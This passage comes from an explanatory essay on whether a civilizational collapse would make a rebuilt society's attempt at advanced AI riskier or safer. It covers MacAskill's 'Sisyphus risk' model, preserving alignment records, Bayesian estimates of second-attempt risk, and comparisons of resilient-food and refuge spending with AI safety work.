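If the collapse came after people had built advanced AI and kept control of it, survivors might inherit instructions for doing both again. MacAskill credits this argument to the researcher Tom Davidson but thinks most of the knowledge would be lost unless people made a special effort to save it.

His first concern is storage, because researchers keep nearly all their work on alignment in digital form. Solid-state drives hold data as electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off, and ordinary ones may start losing data after a few years. Magnetic hard drives last longer, but their moving parts decay, and after decades of disuse a specialist may have to repair them in a dust-free room. Gizmodo's *Imagining the fate of data after the apocalypse* describes a drive, switched off since the early 1980s, that a trustee of a British computing museum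 read in full. But it held only 456 megabytes, and modern drives are more fragile because they pack data much more densely.

Even intact files would be useless without machines to run them on. Capacitors dry out, soldered joints crack, and some equipment won't start without contacting the manufacturer's servers. Film archives such as GitHub's Arctic Code Vault should last 500 to 1,000 years but are harder to read than a book. Much important knowledge was also never written down, such as which training methods worked in practice and how to interpret a system's odd behavior. A collapse that killed 90 to 99 percent of people would kill most of the few experts who know these things. Farming skills would survive far better because so many people have them.

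Several commenters thought MacAskill was too gloomy. One argued that the life of a single drive hardly matters, because copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing. Data can move from device to device indefinitely, much as DNA outlives every body that carries it, but only while somebody keeps copying it. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Will we ever solve the problem of losing data* (2026) makes a similar point about libraries, which preserve knowledge because each generation of librarians repairs the collection and passes on the duty to look after it. Hungry people with no electricity might not keep copying files they could not use.

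Another commenter thought the most important insights about AI algorithms would fit in a small book, if readers were willing to do a lot of hard work to apply them. This reply is better because a printed book doesn't need power or copying. But it works less well for the unwritten skills, and it depends on someone printing the book and storing it safely before the collapse.

A third suggested that survivors could keep some advanced AI systems running on existing hardware for a couple of decades and ask them how to preserve themselves. If that worked, humanity would have little need for a second attempt. OscarD proposed defining a catastrophic setback as one that destroys every aligned superintelligence, regardless of how many years of technological progress are lost.

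The length of the setback affects all of this. In forum comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher argues that losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that small setbacks are more likely than large ones. Many storage drives would still work and some experts would still be alive after ten years, but after several centuries survivors would have little except what someone had printed or engraved.

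Putz expects them to work hard at recovering the rest. Historians would be fascinated by a lost civilization more advanced than their own, and investors could get rich from its discoveries. By the time they were close to building advanced AI again, they would have good tools for reading old drives. They would also know from early on that such AI had existed. Putz thinks this knowledge would change how they governed it and could plausibly make the problem easier.

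That knowledge could survive in ordinary books and stories, so it is the most durable part of his argument. Technical records are harder to recover, because nothing can restore an electric charge that leaked away centuries ago. The profit motive also has a drawback, since investors would pay well for records of how to build powerful AI, and possibly less for records of how to control it.

According to Cotton-Barratt, the outcome depends mainly on how much a society forgets about building AI and how much it forgets about aligning it. A society that forgot everything about AI would face roughly the problem we face now, and could study alignment as it slowly worked out how to build more capable systems. The worst case is a society that remembers how to build highly capable AI but not how to align it, because it could build a dangerous system before learning to control a weak one.

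Cotton-Barratt then began to doubt his own example. If a shortage of computing power held people back, those who already knew how to build AI could spend the wait on useful alignment research. This would partly answer Beckstead's objection to early preparation, because they would know what kind of system they were preparing for. The wait would help only if they used it for this research and the shortage lasted long enough.

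People might also rediscover alignment without any records. Salib points out that some current alignment techniques are closely related to the ones that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behavior, serves both purposes, so anyone who reinvented it to build a capable AI would be well on the way to reinventing a method of aligning one. How much this helps depends on whether such techniques work for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which Salib calls uncertain. If alignment required a separate discovery, people could rebuild AI without making that discovery.

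If civilization collapsed before the AI transition, survivors would be closer to the worst case than if it collapsed after a successful transition. Today's books and papers explain a great deal about building capable AI, but no one has shown that any alignment method in them works on systems far beyond human ability.

### Chance or ignorance

A success might also be evidence about how the next attempt would go, even if every record of it were lost. Simon compares a fair coin with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, when you do not know which. Either coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss. If it does, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50 percent for the fair coin but 100 percent for the trick coin. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws a related distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of existential risk from AI.

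Alignment may be like the trick coin. Simon's example is that people may be able to solve it by brute force with enough data, though we don't know whether they can. If they can, anyone with enough data could do it again, but if success depends partly on luck each time, a later attempt could fail even if an earlier one succeeded.

Most real beliefs lie somewhere between the two coins. As an illustration, suppose there are even odds that every attempt carries no risk or that every attempt carries a 20 percent risk. The risk of the first attempt is then 10 percent. A success is a little more likely in the safe case, so the probability of the 20 percent case falls from one half to

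(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.44.

The risk of the next attempt is 44 percent of 20 percent, or about 8.9 percent. Other beliefs that give the same 10 percent risk at the start lead to very different results:

| Belief before the first attempt | Risk of the first attempt | Risk of the next attempt after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt carries a 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds of 0% or 20% | 10% | 8.9% |
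| 80% odds of 0%, 20% odds of 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 90% odds of 0%, 10% odds of 100% | 10% | 0% |

One success is therefore very reassuring only to people who thought alignment must be either almost always possible or almost always impossible. MacAskill accepted this point and agreed that the risk of AI takeover should be lower in a second attempt than his estimate for the first.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same whoever makes the attempt. The technical difficulty of alignment probably would be the same, since it does not depend on who is in power, but how careful people are could differ considerably. If the first attempt succeeded because cautious developers caught their mistakes in time, that success is weak evidence of how a reckless government would do with the same technology.

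If civilization collapses before the AI transition, the first attempt never produces a result, so it offers none of this reassurance. Survivors might find accounts of how today's AI systems behaved, but those systems are too weak to show whether people can control much stronger ones. In the example where the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, the overall risk would still be 10 percent. The second attempt would be more or less dangerous than ours only to the extent that its builders were less or more careful or well informed.

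## Whether resilience spending reduces AI risk

Resilience spending aims to keep a catastrophe from becoming a collapse or to help survivors rebuild, so it can change the chance that civilization has to attempt the AI transition a second time. Its effect on AI risk depends on when the collapse would happen. A second attempt would replace the first if civilization collapsed before the transition, but would be in addition to it if the collapse followed a successful transition.

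### A collapse before the transition

Let p be the chance that the first attempt ends in existential catastrophe, and p₂ the same chance for the second. Let c be the chance that civilization collapses before the first attempt, and r the chance that it then never recovers. If there is no collapse, the risk is p. If there is one, humanity either fails to recover or recovers and faces p₂. The possibility of collapse therefore changes total risk by

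c × [r + (1 − r)p₂ − p].

Suppose the chance of collapse (c) and the chance of never recovering from it (r) are both 5 percent, and AI risk is 10 percent on the first attempt (p) and 20 percent on the second (p₂). A collapse would raise the risk from 10 to 24 percent. Since a collapse has a 5 percent chance of happening, total risk rises by 0.7 percentage points. Total risk would fall only if p₂ were below about 5.3 percent, because the second attempt has to be safe enough to make up for the chance of never recovering.

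People who are pessimistic about the first attempt can reach the opposite conclusion. If p is 50 percent, the break-even value of p₂ is about 47 percent, so the possibility of collapse would lower total risk even if a second attempt were only slightly safer than ours. If p₂ were still 20 percent, the reduction would be 1.3 points. Anyone who shares Christiano's 50 percent estimate therefore has to judge whether a rebuilt civilization would do slightly better or slightly worse than ours, and the evidence is too weak to settle so small a difference.

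These totals include the chance of never recovering as well as the chance of an AI disaster. Total existential risk is a more sensible measure than AI risk alone. If we counted only AI disasters, anything that stopped survivors from rebuilding would look like a safety measure, because they would never build AI.

None of this would make a collapse desirable, because it would kill billions of people, whom the formula does not count. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik wrote that even if he concluded that catastrophes improved the long-run future, he should never support them and should oppose them whenever that took little effort. He thought it unwise to work against the many people who care deeply about preventing disasters when there are ways to improve the future that everyone can support. For a pessimist about AI, lowering p is one such way. In the example where p is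 50 percent, cutting it to 48.6 percent would lower total risk by as much as the possibility of collapse does, without killing anyone.

### A collapse after the transition

To measure Sisyphus risk, MacAskill writes q for the chance of a catastrophic setback once the first attempt has succeeded. If there is at most one setback, total risk is

p + (1 − p)qp₂.

The second term, the Sisyphus risk, cannot be negative, so preventing a setback never raises total risk, however careful the survivors would be. A first success is some evidence that later attempts would succeed too. This makes the term smaller, but it reaches zero only if p₂ does. One of MacAskill's commenters noted a possible exception. If the first transition had left a small group permanently in power, a setback might give humanity a chance to escape that group's rule.

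To estimate the size of the effect, MacAskill used the figures for the next 100 years that Ord gives in *The Precipice*:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything, including other causes | 1 in 6 |

MacAskill assumed that each attempt carries the total risk of about 17 percent and that q is 10 percent. This adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points. The change for nuclear war is proportionally much larger. If there is a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war after the transition causes a setback, and the second attempt carries a 10 percent risk, nuclear war indirectly contributes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Adding Ord's original 0.1 percent brings its contribution to about 0.6 percent, six times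 as much.

The sixfold increase depends on the 5 percent figure, which MacAskill assumed for the sake of the example. If the figure were 1 percent, the total would be 0.2 percent. He also reads Ord's estimates as covering mainly direct, extinction-like outcomes. If Ord already included some indirect effects, MacAskill's sum counts them twice.

MacAskill expects a second attempt to be more dangerous than ours, so in another example he assumes a 5 percent risk for the first attempt, a 20 percent risk for the second, and a 10 percent chance of a setback. The Sisyphus risk is then about 2 percent, or 40 percent of the first attempt's risk.

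Advanced AI might make such setbacks unlikely. One commenter pointed out that a pandemic cannot kill robots, that robots need mines and power but no farms, and that a few AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of every profession. MacAskill thinks this optimism assumes too fast and complete a transition. Several rival powers might control advanced AI for some decades, and the technology could make biological weapons cheaper and wars quicker to escalate. The commenter's argument is fairly strong for pandemics once robots can run an economy without people, but it is weaker for nuclear war, which would also destroy power stations and chip factories.

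Another commenter thought advanced AI would almost certainly solve climate change. If so, climate-driven collapses would mostly happen before the transition, where they replace the first attempt rather than add to it. By contrast, including the shorter setbacks that worry Cotton-Barratt would raise q, but survivors would also remember more about alignment, so p₂ should be lower.

Short AI timelines make collapse after the AI transition more important to consider. If the chance of collapse is 0.3 percent a year, it is about 9 percent over 30 years but only 0.9 percent over three. So if the transition is three years away, most of this century's collapse risk would come after it, and a collapse then would affect AI risk only if civilization were still vulnerable. The next few years could be unusually dangerous, though, because a country that feared losing the AI race might start a war.

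### Repeated setbacks

A civilization could suffer more than one setback. If every attempt has the same risk p and every success is followed by a setback with probability q, MacAskill shows that the eventual risk E satisfies E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

With p at 10 percent and q at 50 percent, the eventual risk, E, is about 18 percent. As q approaches 100 percent, so does E, because humanity keeps repeating the transition until an attempt fails.

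Sasha Cooper, who writes about humanity's long-term prospects, built a more detailed model. The forum post *two tools for rethinking existential risk* introduces two calculators that treat civilization as moving between states, such as preindustrial, industrial and multiplanetary, with a probability for each move. Cooper defines success as spreading to other stars, and measures the harm of a collapse by how much it lowers the chance of success, as a fraction of how much extinction would lower it.

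| Whose inputs | Chance of success now | Chance after a fall to preindustrial technology | Harm as a share of extinction's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 44% |
| Cooper, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 17% |
| Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 27% |

A fall to early industrial technology does 35, 2 and 9 percent as much harm as extinction on the same three sets of inputs. Cooper's best guess is closer to the pessimistic set, but Cooper warns users not to take any single result too seriously, because the inputs are guesses.

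Much of Cooper's pessimism comes from the fact that each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next might spend longer with weapons that could destroy it and no settlements beyond Earth. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.3 percent and this period lasts 155 years, the chance of getting through it is 0.997^155, or 63 percent. If scarcity makes the period four times as long, the chance falls to 16 percent. Ord replied that he expects the second time to be easier and faster. Cooper answers that survivors could use old blueprints only to get as far as the last civilization did, which would still leave them short of safety.

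The calculators' results show that a collapse could do a substantial fraction of the harm of extinction. They give little indication of how much of that harm would come through AI, because the calculators do not treat AI separately. Cooper thinks AI is unlike other threats because it would probably either bring extinction or lasting safety soon after it arrives, or become one more powerful tool. Cooper hoped to add separate states for civilizations with and without AI.

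Beckstead reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. In his GiveWell essay, he defends a "dual focus" on extinction and on catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people. For almost every danger except AI, he thinks the lesser catastrophe is far more likely. For example, if it were 20 times as likely as extinction, a 5 percent chance that it caused permanent damage would make it as important as extinction. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed about the overall importance of the two but noted that extra money might still do more against extinction, because governments pay so little special attention to the worst cases. Beckstead replied that the lesser catastrophes seemed about as neglected.

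### What the money could buy

The formula for a collapse before the transition can also be used to calculate the value of each purchase. The last column uses the values from the first illustration, in which c and r are 5 percent, p is 10 percent and p₂ is 20 percent.

| Purchase | What it mainly lowers | Fall in total risk from a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | p, the risk of the first attempt | 0.95 points |
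| Preventing wars and pandemics; resilient food | c, the chance of collapse | 0.14 points |
| Refuges | r, the chance of never recovering | 0.04 points |
| Printed archives of alignment research | p₂, the risk of the second attempt | 0.05 points |

Preventing a catastrophe is the best outcome, because it also saves the people the catastrophe would have killed. But governments already spend billions of dollars a year trying to prevent nuclear war, and far less goes to resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes several, including mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper cites an estimate that if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for five years, about 90 percent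 of the war's survivors would starve on present food stocks. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive.

A backup food supply might make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Denkenberger's team estimated this effect from the Cold War, when forecasts of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold and arsenals shrank by about 20 percent. They concluded that extra recklessness might cancel about 1 percent of the food supply's benefit. This estimate rests on one episode, and the Soviet Union was also running out of money at the time, which may have contributed to the reduction in arsenals.

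Refuges are secure sites where people could survive a catastrophe, ideally with advanced equipment and records. They can improve the odds of recovery only a little if recovery is already likely. Beckstead had earlier studied disaster shelters and concluded that new projects could do relatively little to help humanity recover from an event that would otherwise cause extinction. Shulman added that refuges receive plenty of money for other reasons.

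Archives are much cheaper. MacAskill suggests putting the main findings of alignment research on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal, and storing copies in several places. He thinks this could be very valuable for its cost. One commenter doubted it would matter, because a civilization able to rebuild would probably not fail for lack of our notes. The archive helps only if civilization collapses, survivors recover, and its contents apply to the AI they build. But a few thousand printed pages cost so little that even a small chance of helping could justify them. To avoid Cotton-Barratt's worst case, the archive should favor work on controlling AI over instructions for building it.

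Tomasik rejects most spending on recovery, including shelters. Shelters do nothing to prevent the conflict he expects catastrophes to cause, and they might even make leaders less careful. He also worries that the survivors' descendants would spread suffering through space, an objection that people who want humanity to survive will not share. He prefers working directly on cooperation in AI development, which has wider appeal because it involves fewer uncertain steps between the spending and the result.

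MacAskill also concludes that donors have more reason to save some money until after the transition. A commenter objected that safe advanced AI would probably create enormous wealth, so today's savings would add little. A collapse that destroyed the new wealth would probably destroy the savings too. Archives and food research, however, are useful only if they exist before the collapse.

### Costs compared with AI safety work

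In MacAskill's model of repeated setbacks, when p and q are both 10 percent, a one-percentage-point cut in p is worth ten times as much as the same cut in q, because p matters in every attempt, while q matters only by creating more attempts. If p is 50 percent instead, the ratio falls to 3.6.

If lowering q by a percentage point costs less than a tenth as much as lowering p by a point, the ranking reverses and money does more good spent on q. A commenter also questioned whether to compare equal point reductions, since many projects reduce a risk by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. With p at 10 percent and q at 50 percent, a one-point cut in p does 5.6 times as much good as a one-point cut in q, but cutting either by a tenth of its value does almost the same good.

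Denkenberger and colleagues compared the cost-effectiveness of planning and research on resilient foods with that of AI safety work. Their model drew random values from a range for each uncertain number. One version used a survey of researchers, and the other used the judgment of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. With both versions, they estimated that resilient foods were more cost-effective, especially for the first dollars spent, because so little money had gone to them.

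| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times as cost-effective (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the program | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The survey is weak evidence. Only 8 of 32 researchers answered. Two of them co-wrote the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED, the organization Denkenberger co-founded to work on resilient foods. On average, respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42 percent of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg put the loss at 7 percent. In the illustration above, a collapse cuts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 90 to 76 percent, a loss of about 16 percent. The average loss from a nuclear war would be lower, because not every nuclear war would cause a collapse.

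The cost estimate for the food program is also doubtful. One evaluator in The Unjournal's public reviews called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40 percent of the harm from a nuclear war between great powers. The evaluator also noted that the plan seemed to need working supply chains after the war and the paper never compared either program with doing nothing. The research team agreed that its cost estimate was probably too low. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, the average ratios would fall from 20 and 10 to 2 and 1.

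For AI safety, the comparison assumes 500 researchers who each cost $6 million over a career, or $3 billion in all. Doubling their work would prevent 3 percent of AI catastrophes. The average AI risk in the model is about 5 percent. If the risk were 50 percent and the researchers could still prevent the same share of it, AI safety work would be worth nine or ten times as much. Spending on it would then do more good than the 100 millionth dollar spent on food, but still less than the next dollar spent on food.

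Short timelines weaken the case further. The survey version assumes that food preparations stay useful for 20 years on average, and Sandberg's version assumes about 75. According to the paper, advanced AI would shorten this period, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a famine. If the preparations were useful for only three years, the ratios for the 100 millionth dollar would fall from 6 and 4 to roughly 0.9 and 0.2, respectively. Food preparations would still be more cost-effective for the next dollar, with ratios of about 60 and 4. MacAskill's argument is a partial answer, because food preparations would keep their value after the transition if civilization could still collapse.

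Denkenberger has since acknowledged that the world will probably spend far more than $3 billion on AI safety, which should make each extra dollar less valuable. He also thinks the annual risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen. On balance, he doubts the comparison has changed much.

His team told The Unjournal that it wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety. A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, applied the same method to preparing for a world without electricity. It reported 50 to 88 percent confidence that spending about $40 million on such preparation would be more cost-effective than AI safety work, but concluded that AI safety was the more important cause and should receive more money in total.
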